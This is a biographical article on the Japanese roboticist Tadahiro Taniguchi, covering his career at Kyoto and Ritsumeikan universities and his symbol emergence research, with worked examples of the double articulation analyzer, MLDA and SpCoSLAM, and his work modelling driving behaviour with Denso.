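# Tadahiro Taniguchi: his career and research at Ritsumeikan University, Panasonic and Kyoto University

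## Education, appointments and honours

Tadahiro Taniguchi (谷口忠大, born in Kyoto in 1978) is a Japanese researcher in artificial intelligence and robotics and a professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics. He studies how people and robots come to share words and concepts even though they cannot observe one another's thoughts. He is best known for symbol emergence in robotics, a research programme in which he and his colleagues build robots that learn concepts and words from their sensors and the people around them. He taught at Ritsumeikan University, a private university based in Kyoto, from 2008 to 2024, and from 2017 he also held a post at Panasonic. He invented Bibliobattle, a game in which people present books in short timed talks and the audience votes for the book it most wants to read.

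### Two terms his work depends on

Taniguchi uses the term "symbol emergence system" for a group of agents whose shared signs arise from their own experience and interaction, and in turn constrain how each agent thinks and communicates. For example, light has no border between green and blue, but the speakers of a language settled on one through use, and a child who wants to be understood then has to sort colours the way they do. In *記号創発ロボティクスから実世界言語理解知能への展望*, a lecture on symbol emergence and language understanding in robots, Taniguchi (2022) warned against assuming that a true, scientific category of "blue" exists. He described the two-way influence between individuals and their shared signs as a micro-macro loop, in which individuals' behaviour produces an overall order, and that order gives their behaviour a function it would not otherwise have. In language, that function is communication,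 because an existing convention lets a sound carry a message.

Taniguchi uses "symbol" in the sense of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who treated a symbol as a relation among a sign (the word "apple"), an object (the fruit) and an interpretant, which is roughly the sign's effect on whoever interprets it. This is different from the discrete tokens that a computer program manipulates. A robot with a dictionary in its memory does not yet have symbols in Peirce's sense, because its designer is still the one interpreting the words.

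A probabilistic generative model is a mathematical account of how hidden causes produce observed data. Write z for a hidden cause and y for an observation. The model consists of p(z), the probability of each cause before any observation, and p(y | z), the probability of each observation given the cause. Bayes' rule runs the model backwards, from data to cause:

p(z | y) = p(y | z) p(z) / p(y)

Suppose a robot has handled rattles and soft toys equally often, and that 90% of rattles but only 10% of soft toys make a noise when shaken. If it shakes an unseen object and hears a noise, the probability that the object is a rattle is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.9. The robots in Taniguchi's research have a harder problem because they aren't given the categories. They have to estimate the categories and the probabilities together, from what they see, hear and touch.

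### From Kyoto to Ritsumeikan and back

Taniguchi earned all his degrees at Kyoto University. Ritsumeikan University's *Symbol emergence system science to create real-world AI*, a profile partly in his own words, dates his graduation from the Faculty of Engineering to 2001. His entry in Kyoto University's staff database, *谷口 忠大*, is the source for the dates of his later degrees and academic posts. Fellowships from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), a public funding agency, supported him through the end of his doctorate and the period after it. Ritsumeikan's College of Information Science and Engineering hired him in 2008. He rose there from assistant professor to full professor, and spent a year at Imperial College London during that time.

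| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First degree, engineering | Kyoto University |
| March 2003 | Master's, engineering | Kyoto University |
| From April 2005 | JSPS research fellow | Kyoto University |
| March 2006 | Doctorate, engineering | Kyoto University |
| April 2008 – March 2010 | Assistant professor | Ritsumeikan University |
| April 2010 – March 2017 | Associate professor | Ritsumeikan University |
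| September 2015 – September 2016 | Visiting associate professor | Imperial College London |
| April 2017 – March 2024 | Professor | Ritsumeikan University |
| Since April 2024 | Professor, Graduate School of Informatics | Kyoto University |
| Since 2024 | Affiliate research professor | Ritsumeikan University |

The official accounts differ on a few of these dates. *Biography*, on his own website, lists his last JSPS fellowship as running until March 2009, a year into the Ritsumeikan job. Kyoto University puts the fellowship before the job, so March 2009 may have been the planned end of a fellowship that he left early. *Taniguchi Tadahiro*, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) record of his public research grants, lists him as an associate professor from 2009 and a Kyoto professor from 2023, while Kyoto University gives April 2010 and April 2024. NII compiles these affiliations from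 project records, and the Japanese fiscal year runs from April to March. A report on fiscal 2009 that he filed just after his promotion would carry the new title, which probably explains the discrepancy.

NII lists him for 2026 as a professor at both Kyoto's Graduate School of Informatics and Ritsumeikan's Research Organization of Science and Technology. The Ritsumeikan post is a visiting one. Kyoto University describes him as visiting research faculty with the rank of professor, while Ritsumeikan's English title is "Affiliate Research Professor". At Kyoto he belongs to the cognitive systems group of the Department of Informatics, and in his first year back he taught information and coding theory and a course on statistics and AI.

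Taniguchi has kept a real connection to Ritsumeikan. His laboratory there, the Emergent Systems Laboratory, stayed open when he left and moved from the informatics faculty to the same research organization, according to a notice listed with the laboratory's *Ryosuke Yamaki, a second-year PhD student, has been selected*. In 2025 the laboratory was still reporting his lectures and newspaper columns along with its members' prizes.

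NII lists 16 publicly funded projects involving Taniguchi, nine of which he led. The first he led, in 2008 and 2009, was on robots that learn by imitating people's continuous movement without anyone first dividing it into separate actions. Senior colleagues at Kyoto led the two earliest of the 16. Hiroshi Kawakami's project was on the benefits of inconvenience in system design, and Tetsuo Sawaragi's was on systems that use signs.

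### Doctoral research: the dual-schema model

As a doctoral student, Taniguchi worked most closely with Sawaragi. The university's record of the thesis lists Sawaragi as chief examiner, with two other professors, and has no entry for a supervisor. Sawaragi very probably supervised the thesis, because in Japan the supervisor commonly chairs the examination and the two men wrote the main papers on the subject together.

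They started from the symbol-grounding problem, which is that symbols written by a robot's designer have no connection to the world as the robot experiences it. The usual machine-learning methods had a related limitation. According to *Self-organization of inner symbols for chase* (2004), the designers of the machine or the task decide most of what an agent learns, whereas future agents would have to find for themselves which concepts are worth learning. The dual-schema model was an attempt to build such an agent, one that would form its own categories of situation from its movements and the sensor readings that followed, without labels from a teacher.

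The idea came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who explained infants' learning through schemas, organized patterns of perceiving and acting. Piaget held that a child fits new experience into an existing schema (assimilation) and adjusts the schema when the fit is poor (accommodation). Over time, in his account, a schema settles into balance or splits into several. *Assimilation and accommodation for self-organizational learning of autonomous robots* (2003) introduced the model by dividing Piaget's schema into a perceptual part and an intentional part. Later papers call the intentional part an action schema.

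In *Autonomous robot's symbol generation through interaction with dynamic environment*, Taniguchi and Sawaragi (2004) described a robot that holds several perceptual schemas and several action schemas and switches between them. A perceptual schema is a small predictive model of one kind of environment. It learns how the robot's present state Sₜ and action Aₜ relate to the state that follows, Sₜ₊₁. An action schema links the present state to the next state the robot should aim for, and the robot plans its movements from that.

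Instead of relying on a teacher, the robot compares prediction errors. Each perceptual schema has a history of these errors, and their usual size sets the width of its category. If a new experience produces an error of about the usual size, it falls inside the category, and the schema keeps learning from it. After a run of experiences that fit badly, the robot splits off a new schema. The boundary between two categories therefore depends on what the robot has experienced and how well it predicted those experiences.

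They tested the model on a robot face whose camera could turn sideways and up and down, with a blue ball moving in front of it. Taniguchi and Sawaragi (2004) gave a fuller account of the work in *Dual-Schemata Model*, where they reported that the face learned to chase a ball moving in various ways without rewards or teaching signals. It began with one perceptual schema and acquired three more, and these four matched the four kinds of ball movement that the human observers distinguished.

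The experiment involved only one ball and four movements, and the researchers had built in the three action schemas at the start. The robot learned for itself to divide the ball's behaviour into kinds. Taniguchi and Sawaragi wrote that "chasing" was the observers' description, and that one could not say what the activity meant for the robot. The robot had formed categories, but it took a human interpreter to treat them as meaningful symbols.

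Taniguchi's doctoral thesis, *環境との相互作用に基づく自律適応系の構成論的研究* (2006), extended the model. One set of experiments varied the camera's angle of view and the time between actions. The categories changed with the robot's body, and schemas split most readily at an intermediate setting. Another set used a ball on a flat plate mounted on a moving cart. The same tilt of the plate had different effects at different times because of the cart's motion, which the robot could not observe directly. The robot still learned ways of controlling the ball that it could reuse under conditions it had not met in training. When the experimenters changed the rewarded behaviour from holding the ball at the centre to rolling it in a circle, the robot detected the change and formed a separate action schema. A version of the model for more complicated dynamics, tested on swinging up a pendulum whose length changes, added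 new concepts more stably than MOSAIC, an existing computational model of the cerebellum.

The eighth chapter introduces signs. Taniguchi combined the schema model with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule from neuroscience under which a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker depending on which fires first. In a simulation of a small mobile robot, sounds accompanied changes in what the robot was rewarded for. The robot came to use the sounds as an early warning and switched schemas sooner than it could have by waiting for its predictions to fail. A sound had become a rudimentary sign, because it could trigger a response that previously only the change itself had triggered. The conference version, *Emergence of semiosis by connecting Shcema model and STDP learning rule* (Taniguchi and Sawaragi, 2006), described this as symbol emergence in an autonomous agent.

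Unlike his later theory, the thesis dealt with a single agent. The simulated robot learned what a sound indicated, but it had no partner that was also learning, so the sound's meaning was not a convention that the two could have settled differently. Taniguchi recalls in the Ritsumeikan profile that as a student he wondered how people understand the meaning of words without being able to look into another person's head, and that he arrived at the concept of symbol emergence systems during his graduate studies. His thesis gave a possible account of how one learner forms categories and attaches signals to them, but left open how several learners, each with private categories, come to use the same signals. He pursued that question in Sawaragi's project on signs, which ran from 2007 to 2011, and in his 2010 book *コミュニケーションするロボットは創れるか* ("Can we build robots that communicate?"), whose subtitle already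 refers to a symbol emergence system.

### Honours

Taniguchi's early prizes came from the two Japanese societies for control engineers, the Society of Instrument and Control Engineers (SICE) and the Institute of Systems, Control and Information Engineers (ISCIE). The table below lists the main honours for which he is a named winner. It leaves out Bibliobattle's 2012 Library of the Year prize, a 2010 invention award, finalist places and various awards for single conference papers.

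| Year | Award | Awarding body | Work honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Academic encouragement award | SICE | Conference paper on robots that acquire new action concepts as people change their rewards |
| 2005 | Paper award | ISCIE | Paper unspecified |
| 2007 | Encouragement award and Sunahara Prize | ISCIE | Conference paper on reinforcement learning in joint tasks whose goal changes |
| 2020 | Education award | Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers, robotics division | Illustrated robotics textbook |
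| 2020 | Publishing award | Japan Society of Kansei Engineering | Book on the benefits of inconvenience |
| 2021 | *Advanced Robotics* Best Survey Paper Award | Robotics Society of Japan | Survey unspecified |
| 2023 | Best Paper Award | IEEE/SICE International Symposium on System Integration | Paper unspecified |
| 2024 | *Advanced Robotics* Best Survey Paper Award | Robotics Society of Japan | 2023 survey of world models and predictive coding in robotics |

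The paper that won the 2005 SICE award has the same subject as the sixth chapter of the thesis, reward as a form of social interaction. It also won the prize for best presentation at that year's Intelligent System Symposium.

Both of Taniguchi's 2020 awards were for books he wrote with others. The mechanical engineers' society JSME lists him and Hitoshi Kino as winners for *イラストで学ぶロボット工学* ("Learning robotics through illustrations") in *過去の受賞一覧（年度別）* (2025), but Kyoto University's list of his books credits that volume to Kino alone. The book on inconvenience had twelve authors. JSKE's *2020 年 日本感性工学会各賞表彰* (2020) lists it among five books honoured that year by the society, whose field, kansei engineering, studies how people feel about products. The book came from the same line of research as Kawakami's projects.

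He has twice won the survey award of *Advanced Robotics*, an English-language robotics journal. The Emergent Systems Laboratory announced the first award in *Prof. Taniguchi won the 9th Advanced Robotics Best Survey Paper Award*, which does not name the survey. The second award is missing from Kyoto University's list, but the laboratory's *Prof. Taniguchi won the Advanced Robotics Best Survey Paper Award* identifies the article, which is on how robots might learn to predict what they will observe next. Taniguchi is the first of its eleven authors.

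The 2023 symposium award is harder to attribute. Kyoto University lists three of Taniguchi's papers from that meeting, each with another researcher as first author and Taniguchi as last, the usual position for the head of a laboratory. If one of them won, the first author deserves at least as much credit as Taniguchi.

Taniguchi co-authored work that won several later awards for his students and colleagues. Hikaru Nakagawa, a graduate of the Emergent Systems Laboratory, won the Franklin V. Taylor Memorial Award at a 2024 IEEE conference for work on household robots that interpret pointing, according to the laboratory's announcement, *Alumnus Hikaru Nakagawa and his colleagues won the Franklin V. Taylor Memorial*. Another graduate, Taichi Sakaguchi, won the best paper award at that year's IEEE robotic computing conference, according to the laboratory's *Taichi Sakaguchi, a 2023 graduate, won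 the Best Paper Award at IRC2024!* Also in 2024, the Robotics Society of Japan gave a research and technology award to a paper on robots that act on vague spoken requests. Yoshinobu Hagiwara was its first author, according to the laboratory. Akira Taniguchi, a Ritsumeikan colleague with the same surname, was first author of the paper that won the 2025 prize for the best research paper in *Advanced Robotics*. Tadahiro Taniguchi is the last of its six authors in the Robotics Society of Japan's *Advanced Robotics Best Paper Award* listing.

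## Robots that learn concepts and words: the Ritsumeikan years

At Ritsumeikan, Taniguchi moved from a simulated robot that reacted to a warning sound to robots that could learn words from people. In Ritsumeikan University's *The Future of Robots and AI*, a 2017 conversation with the roboticist Sadao Kawamura, he called this programme "the reverse engineering of human intelligence" and traced it to the limits of 1980s AI. Those limits had led his research community to pay more attention to the body. People build their understanding from physical experience and contact with others, and he wanted machines to acquire concepts and language the same way.

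### Symbol grounding and symbol emergence

Taniguchi's doctoral work had started from the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad compared programs that define each symbol with other symbols to a merry-go-round, because a chain of definitions never reaches the things the words are about.

In *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, a 2015 survey published in the journal *Advanced Robotics* in 2016, Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues called Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed. They argued that Harnad had started from the wrong kind of symbol, the discrete token of computer science. According to the survey, human symbols have three properties. They mean nothing until someone interprets them, they change over time with no objectively true version for a designer to copy, and the system a society shares differs from the representations in any one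 member's head. Harnad's problem deals with the first property and almost ignores the other two. Taniguchi thinks the prior question is how a community comes to have symbols at all.

Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues went further in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018), saying that the symbol emergence problem replaces the grounding problem. This somewhat overstates the break, because both surveys still require words to connect with a robot's experience. They add that the robot should form its own categories and keep adjusting them as people's usage shifts.

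For an engineer, the main change is that the robot learns without labelled examples. An ordinary image recognizer learns from pictures that people have labelled "apple" or "cup", so its categories are fixed before it starts. In *Toward Robots We Can Live Together*, a 2023 Ritsumeikan University interview, Taniguchi objected to treating human labels as always correct. He pointed out that parents also have to guess what a child means by its unfinished words. A robot in his programme has to work out how many categories there are, where one ends and the next begins, and which stretches of sound are words. Its designers have to check whether it groups things as people do, because they can't simply count correct answers when the robot's "category 4" has no official name.

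### The double articulation analyzer

In speech, meaningless sounds form words and words form sentences, a two-level structure that linguists call double articulation. Infants hear a continuous signal with neither level marked, yet eight-month-olds can pick out words from how often one sound follows another. Taniguchi tried to do this by machine with his double articulation analyzer, which originally worked in two steps.

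The first step uses a hidden Markov model, which treats a signal as the output of a hidden state that changes from time to time. Each state produces its own typical range of readings. Engineers usually fix the number of states in advance, but this version, a "sticky" hierarchical Dirichlet process model, estimates it from the data and gives extra probability to staying in the same state. The states serve as the "letters" of the signal. In the second step, a nested Pitman-Yor language model groups the letters into words. It gives higher probability to words it has already used but leaves a little for any new string.

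A toy case shows how this works. Taniguchi, Nagasaka and Nakashima (2015), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Double Articulation Analyzer for Direct Language Acquisition*, tested their software on an artificial language with five letters, whose readings centre on 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Its words include [3 2], [1 3 5] and [1 5]. Suppose that the analyzer receives these twelve readings:

| Reading | 15.2 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 5.2 | 25.0 | 24.9 |
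|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Merging the repeats gives 3 2 1 3 5 1 5. To divide this string, the language model needs a probability for each candidate word. Leaving out the influence of the preceding word, a simplified Pitman-Yor formula for a word w that has already occurred c times is

p(w) = (c − d) / (n + θ) + p₀(w) × (θ + dK) / (n + θ)

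Here n is the number of words so far, K is the number of different words among them, and p₀(w) is the probability of spelling w by chance. The settings d and θ control how readily the model adds new words, and both were 0.1 in the experiments. Only the second term applies to a new word. Suppose the model has so far found the words [3 2], [1 3 5] and [1 5] twice each in the other sentences, so n = 6 and K = 3, and each letter contributes a factor of 1/10 to p₀(w). Each familiar word then has a probability of about 0.31, and the division [3 2] [1 3 5] [1 5] scores about 0.31³, or 0.03. The division [3 2 1] [3 5] [1 5] needs two new words, with probabilities of about 0.000066 and 0.00066, and its score is roughly two million times lower.

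The analyzer starts without these counts, so it first divides the sentences arbitrarily. It then revises the division one sentence at a time, using the words it currently finds in the other sentences, until it settles on recurring strings as words. Taniguchi and his colleagues first used the method on human movement, where a baseball pitch is a "word" made of smaller motions such as raising a knee, and later on driving data.

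Speech was harder because the first step makes more mistakes with it. Suppose the seventh reading is 12.4 instead of 15.0. That is slightly closer to 10 than to 15, so the first step assigns it letter 2, and the familiar word [1 3 5] becomes [1 2 5]. Because [1 2 5] is a new word, it is nearly 5,000 times less probable than [1 3 5]. The second step can't repair the error because it receives only the letters, which don't show that the reading was almost as close to 15 as to 10.

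The later version infers both levels together, using a single generative model in which each word leads to the next, a word determines its letters, and each letter lasts for some time and produces readings. To judge whether a stretch of signal is [1 3 5], the program adds up the probabilities of all the ways those three letters could divide the time. In the toy case, if the readings have a variance of 1, a reading of 12.4 is only 1.65 times as likely under letter 2 as under letter 3. Knowledge of the words makes the odds thousands to one for [1 3 5], which easily outweighs the slight evidence for letter 2.

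On the artificial language, with the noisiest readings, the joint version scored 0.62 for words and the two-step version scored 0.13. These are adjusted Rand index scores, where 0 means random grouping and 1 means perfect grouping.

In the speech test, two men and two women each read 30 made-up sentences aloud twice. The sentences combined five Japanese words made only of vowels: *aioi*, *aue*, *ao*, *ie* and *uo*. The main baseline was Julius, an open-source speech recognizer that had learned its sounds from a large body of labelled speech. In some conditions Julius also had the complete word list.

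| Method | Labelled speech | Word list | Sound score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint analyzer, most probable of 20 runs | No | No | 0.596 | 0.529 |
| Joint analyzer, average of 20 runs | No | No | 0.561 | 0.401 |
| Two-step analyzer | No | No | 0.590 | 0.090 |
| Julius with the better word-discovery program | Yes | No | 0.554 | 0.337 |
| Julius, simpler sound model | Yes | Yes | 0.586 | 0.487 |
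| Julius, fuller sound model | Yes | Yes | 0.548 | 0.616 |

The comparison between the two analyzers is the most informative. They recognized sounds about equally well, but the joint version was far better at finding words, which is consistent with the argument for joint inference. Choosing the best run was fair because the program ranked the runs by their probability under its own model, without using the correct answers.

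The result against Julius is less impressive than it looks, because the analyzer had learned from one speaker at a time, while Julius used a general model of many speakers. When Taniguchi and colleagues pooled recordings from all four people, the analyzer's word score fell to 0.104, while Julius with its fuller sound model and the word list scored 0.599. The analyzer tended to put the same vowel from different people into different categories. The researchers had also limited it to seven sounds and seven words, not far above the true five of each. The experiment was good evidence for a principle but fell far short of what infants achieve, since the test had no consonants and even this small task took about four hours of computing.

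### Categories from sight, sound and touch

The analyzer found words without learning what they meant. To learn their meanings, a robot needs to notice what is present when it hears them. Tomoaki Nakamura and Takayuki Nagai, both then at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, had been working on this problem by starting with objects rather than words. In his 2022 lecture slides, Taniguchi credits Nakamura with this line of robot research from 2009.

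Their method, multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (MLDA), adapts a technique for sorting documents by topic. The original technique treats a document as a bag of words and looks for hidden topics that make some words likely to occur together. In the robot version, objects replace documents and categories replace topics. Taniguchi and colleagues write in the 2016 survey that the robot turned an object in its hand to photograph it from many sides, squeezed it several times with pressure sensors, and shook it next to its microphones. Software then sorted the readings from each sense into a fixed set of typical features and counted them. MLDA looked for categories that would explain all the counts together.

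A category of this kind allows the robot to predict one sense from another. If z stands for the category, then

p(touch | sight) = Σ p(touch | z) p(z | sight)

where the sum runs over all categories. Suppose that a robot sees an object and gives an 80% chance to soft toy and 20% to cup, and that a squeeze feels soft for 90% of soft toys but only 5% of cups. It should expect softness with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.73, before touching anything.

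The robot treats words as one more kind of sensory input. If people often say "soft" while the robot squeezes things that yield, it links the word to its tactile readings. *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021) notes that such words also affect the categories, so the way a person talks can change how the robot groups objects.

Nakamura's robot sorted household objects much as people did, even without words. The 2016 survey concluded that human categories partly follow a structure already present in what we see, hear and feel. I think this supports only a modest claim, since people had chosen the objects, the sensors and the features. *SERKET* (2017) also cites an earlier finding by Nakamura's group that combining the senses gave more human-like categories.

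*SERKET* proposed a way for engineers to connect models like MLDA into a larger cognitive system. Nakamura and others in the group also removed some of MLDA's restrictions. One version estimated the number of categories from the data, another arranged categories in a hierarchy (a plastic bottle is a kind of water container), and a third learned attributes such as "hard" or "green" as well as kinds of object. Taniguchi worked on how a robot should choose its next action. In *Multimodal Hierarchical Dirichlet Process-based Active Perception* (2015), the robot chooses to look at, grasp or shake an object, depending on which action should give it the most information about the object's category.

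Naoto Iwahashi, later at Okayama Prefectural University, had started earlier than most of them. He built robots that learned speech sounds, words and some grammar from people, and his LCore system combined speech with vision and touch. The robot also estimated which assumptions it shared with its user, and used that estimate to interpret ambiguous requests.

These lines of work were combined in 2012, when Takaya Araki, Nakamura, Nagai, Shogo Nagasaka, Taniguchi and Iwahashi published a paper on a robot that learned objects and words together. The robot used MLDA with the Pitman-Yor word finder also used in the double articulation analyzer, so Taniguchi and his Ritsumeikan student Nagasaka probably contributed on the language side. Information about which object was present helped the robot divide speech into words, though its accuracy fell as it misheard more sounds. In 2014, Nakamura led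 a paper with most of the same colleagues that aimed to reduce this problem by updating the robot's object categories and language model in turn. According to the 2018 survey by Taniguchi and colleagues, one robot of this kind learned about 70 appropriate words from a user in a month. *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery based on Double Articulation Analysis with Co-occurrence cues* (2022) combined the analyzer itself with MLDA.

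### SpCoSLAM: learning a map and its place names

Place names are a good test of the programme's argument because no manufacturer can know in advance what a family calls its rooms. Akira Taniguchi led the research on place names. He received his doctorate from Ritsumeikan in 2018 and became a lecturer there in 2022, according to his 2025 talk *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots*.

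*Online Spatial Concept and Lexical Acquisition with Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2017) introduced SpCoSLAM. Akira Taniguchi wrote the paper with Yoshinobu Hagiwara and Tadahiro Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan and Tetsunari Inamura of the National Institute of Informatics. In 2019, Hagiwara led a paper that extended object categorization from one robot to two communicating agents, a step towards the naming game.

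SLAM, or simultaneous localization and mapping, is a standard method by which a robot builds a map while working out where it is on that map. SpCoSLAM adds "spatial concepts", each of which links a region of the map with the look of the scene and the words people use there. The program keeps 30 competing hypotheses, called particles, about the robot's path, the map and the places. When someone speaks, it goes through these steps:

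1. It turns the speech into possible strings of syllables, using its current dictionary.
2. Each particle estimates the robot's position and divides the syllables into words.
3. Each particle assigns the moment to an existing place category or starts a new one.
4. The program weights each particle by how well it predicted the laser readings, the camera image and the words.
5. Each particle updates its map and places, and the best one supplies a new dictionary.
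6. The program copies successful particles and drops poor ones.

The choice in the third step starts from prior probabilities. After n earlier utterances, a category containing m of them has a prior of m / (n + α), and a new category has α / (n + α). The researchers set α to 20. After 30 utterances, a category containing six of them would start at 6/50, or 12%, and a new category at 40%. The position, image and words then change these probabilities, often by a lot.

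For the test, the researchers replayed an existing recording of a robot driving through a building and added 50 Japanese utterances, covering ten places with nine names. They compared SpCoSLAM with two simpler online methods and an older batch method, which processed all the data at once. A score of 1 meant that the program grouped the utterances exactly as a person did. For place categories, SpCoSLAM scored 0.347, about the same as the better of the simpler online methods (0.348) and far below the batch method (0.805). For positions on the map, it scored 0.744, higher than the simpler online methods but below the batch method (0.856). It was much better at estimating the number of categories than the batch method, which found about 19 on average for the nine names.

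SpCoSLAM also split words less often. The other methods broke *kyuukeijo* ("break room") into *kyuu ke i jo*, while SpCoSLAM recognized it as a single word with slight errors, *kyuuqkirijo*. When the researchers tested nine spoken commands of the form "go to X", SpCoSLAM did best overall among the online methods. The test showed that the parts could work together, but with only nine commands and no live conversation, it gave little evidence of how a robot would perform in a home. *Improved and Scalable Online Learning of Spatial Concepts and Language Models* (2018) developed the algorithm further, and *Spatial Concept-Based Navigation with Human Speech Instructions* (2020) used the learned places for navigation.

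### How the book and surveys defined the field

The researchers held their first organized session on symbol emergence in robotics at a Japanese conference in 2011. Taniguchi used the field's name as the title of his 2014 book, *記号創発ロボティクス* ("Symbol emergence in robotics"), published by Kodansha, and the 2016 survey introduced the field in English. In the survey, Taniguchi, Nagai, Nakamura, Iwahashi, Tetsuya Ogata and Hideki Asoh presented object categories, word discovery and double articulation as parts of one project, whose first aim was to build a robot that acquires language as a child does. Much of the work the survey covered was by other people, and some of it was done before the field had its name.

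The 2018 survey grew out of a week-long workshop in Japan in 2015 and had eleven authors, from Japan, Europe, Turkey and South Africa. It drew on evolution, neuroscience and child development, and aimed to standardize the terminology. It defines a category as a grouping that an agent can form from sensor data alone. For a concept, the agent must also be able to extract what is essential to the category and connect it with language. By these definitions, MLDA formed categories when it used sensor data alone, although earlier papers called them concepts.

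The experiments also did not fully match the field's definition. Taniguchi's argument against Harnad rested on symbols being social and changeable, but in most of these experiments a single robot learned established words from people. The robot could adapt to its users but had no real part in deciding what the words meant.

### The challenge from large language models

Large language models have since learned to use language fluently from text, without a body or a childlike period of development. Engineers can now give a robot one of these models, which undercuts the 2016 survey's engineering argument that a robot must be able to learn language unsupervised, from its own interactions, if it is to live with people for long.

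Taniguchi has conceded part of this. In *深層学習と記号システムのその先へ*, his June 2024 slides for a Japanese government panel, he wrote that the original vision of symbol emergence in robotics had not been achieved and needed new developments. The same slides show RT-1, a robot-control model trained on 130,000 episodes that 13 robots recorded over 17 months, compared with the 50 utterances SpCoSLAM had learned from.

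Taniguchi replies that language models learn from language that human society had already formed. Their success doesn't explain how people who can't observe one another's thoughts created a language from which a machine could learn so much, and he wondered whether the impressive thing was language itself. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) argue that the models inherit a structure that people with bodies put into language, though they acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited. He later built on this argument to claim that a language model is a collective world model.

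*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), a blog post that defends the grounding requirement, agrees that the texts came from "grounded human heads" but calls a model's reliance on them cheating. On this view, words are grounded only for a system that can act on the things they refer to, or that builds on that ability. The two sides disagree about how much of the text's connection to the world survives in the model.

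In a 2026 plenary talk, *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs*, Taniguchi argued that text isn't enough for robots, which need language joined to a body and to a model of what their actions will do. He also suggested that language could shape a robot's low-level perception as well as its planning. This is a reasonable defence of the research question, but it means giving up the idea that a useful robot has to learn language from scratch. The strongest remaining practical argument for the Ritsumeikan methods is that they can learn things no text contains, such as which room a particular family calls the study.

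## Work outside the university: Denso, Panasonic and Bibliobattle

### Driving as a language

Taniguchi's method for finding words in speech also works on other signals, and its main industrial application was driving. Denso, a Japanese maker of car parts, wanted cars to recognize what their drivers were doing. Bando, Takenaka and colleagues explained in *Driving Scene Recognition based on Multimodal Latent Topic Model* (2013) that driver-assistance systems of the time relied on simple physical measures, such as the time left before a collision. These measures worked well just before a crash, but drivers think more abstractly and further ahead.

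Takashi Bando and Kazuhito Takenaka of Denso worked on the problem with Taniguchi and his student Shogo Nagasaka. Kentaro Hitomi of Toyota's InfoTechnology Center joined them on several papers. The researchers assumed that driving has the same two-level structure as speech. In an example from Taniguchi and colleagues, a driver turning right at an intersection brakes, turns the wheel right, accelerates, straightens the wheel and accelerates again. Little can be inferred about the driver's intention from braking alone, because drivers also brake when they park or join a queue. The researchers called the elementary actions "driving letters" and the manoeuvres "driving words", and used the double articulation analyzer to find both in unlabelled recordings.

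*Contextual scene segmentation of driving behavior based on double articulation analyzer* (Takenaka, Bando and colleagues, 2012) was an early test of whether these words meant anything to people. It compared the analyzer's divisions with those made by human observers. The boundaries between driving words fell close to the points where people thought the car's direction, its surroundings or the driving scene had changed.

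The words also helped with prediction. Suppose a driver's past recordings contain 40 words beginning with "brake", of which 30 continue with "stop" and 10 with "steer right". After the driver brakes, a right turn has a probability of about 25%. Once the driver also steers right, only the right turn fits, and the model can predict the remaining three letters together. A model based only on which letter tends to follow which must predict each one separately, so its errors build up. *Semiotic prediction of driving behavior using unsupervised double articulation analyzer*, a 2012 conference paper by Taniguchi, Nagasaka and colleagues, reported predictions two to six times longer than those of some conventional methods, on both synthetic and real driving data.

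### Predicting when a manoeuvre will end

A car that offers help also needs to know when the current manoeuvre will end. The original analyzer was poorly suited to this because it gave each letter the same chance of ending at every moment, however long it had already lasted. Nagasaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2013), in *A Prediciton Method for Changing Point of Driver's Intention*, gave each letter a typical duration instead, using a Poisson distribution. If a letter lasts λ time steps on average and has already lasted t, then its expected remaining time is

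λ × P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t) − t

where X is the letter's total duration. For a letter that averages 10 steps and has lasted 8, this gives 10 × 0.870 / 0.780 − 8, or about 3.2 steps. The program then adds the average durations of the letters still to come. If those are 15 and 5 steps, the manoeuvre should end in about 23 steps.

Often the driver could be in the middle of any of several words, so the program combines their durations, weighted by probability. In one trial the distribution had peaks near 40 and 100 steps. Its average was too high, but one of the peaks was close to the true time. An assistance system would do better to use the whole distribution, since the average of a short stop and a long turn may be a time when neither ends.

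That first test used only synthetic data, ten sequences built from 10 letters and 20 words. The new method gave the true ending time a higher probability than a simpler model did in seven of the ten, with an average error of less than 50 steps. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Modeling of Driving Behavior and Prediction of Contextual Changing Points*, Taniguchi, Nagasaka and colleagues (2015) applied the method to recordings from real cars on driving circuits at a factory, where it predicted the end of a driving word more accurately than the methods they compared it with. In *Sequence Prediction of Driving Behavior Using Double Articulation Analyzer*, Taniguchi, Nagasaka and colleagues (2016) added data from a public road and again reported better long-term predictions of the sequence of letters.

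### Naming the scene

A driving word has no name that a person would understand, which is a problem if the car is supposed to talk to its driver. Bando and colleagues addressed this with multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation, the method that Nakamura's robots had used to sort household objects. They applied it to driving scenes instead of objects, using three kinds of data: the car's behaviour, the view from a forward camera and tags that people had attached to the video.

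The data came from about 80 minutes of driving on a 69-kilometre course of city streets and expressways. Nine people tagged the video with details such as the number of lanes, congestion and the type of vehicle ahead. The analyzer divided the drive into scenes, and the program learned 100 hidden topics from a random selection of these scenes. It then predicted the tags for the other scenes using only the car's behaviour and the camera images.

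Each video frame supplied 3,072 visual features but only one behavioural feature and nine people's tags, so the researchers adjusted the weights to stop the images from dominating. They also reduced the influence of very common tags, because the program would otherwise output "accelerating" too often.

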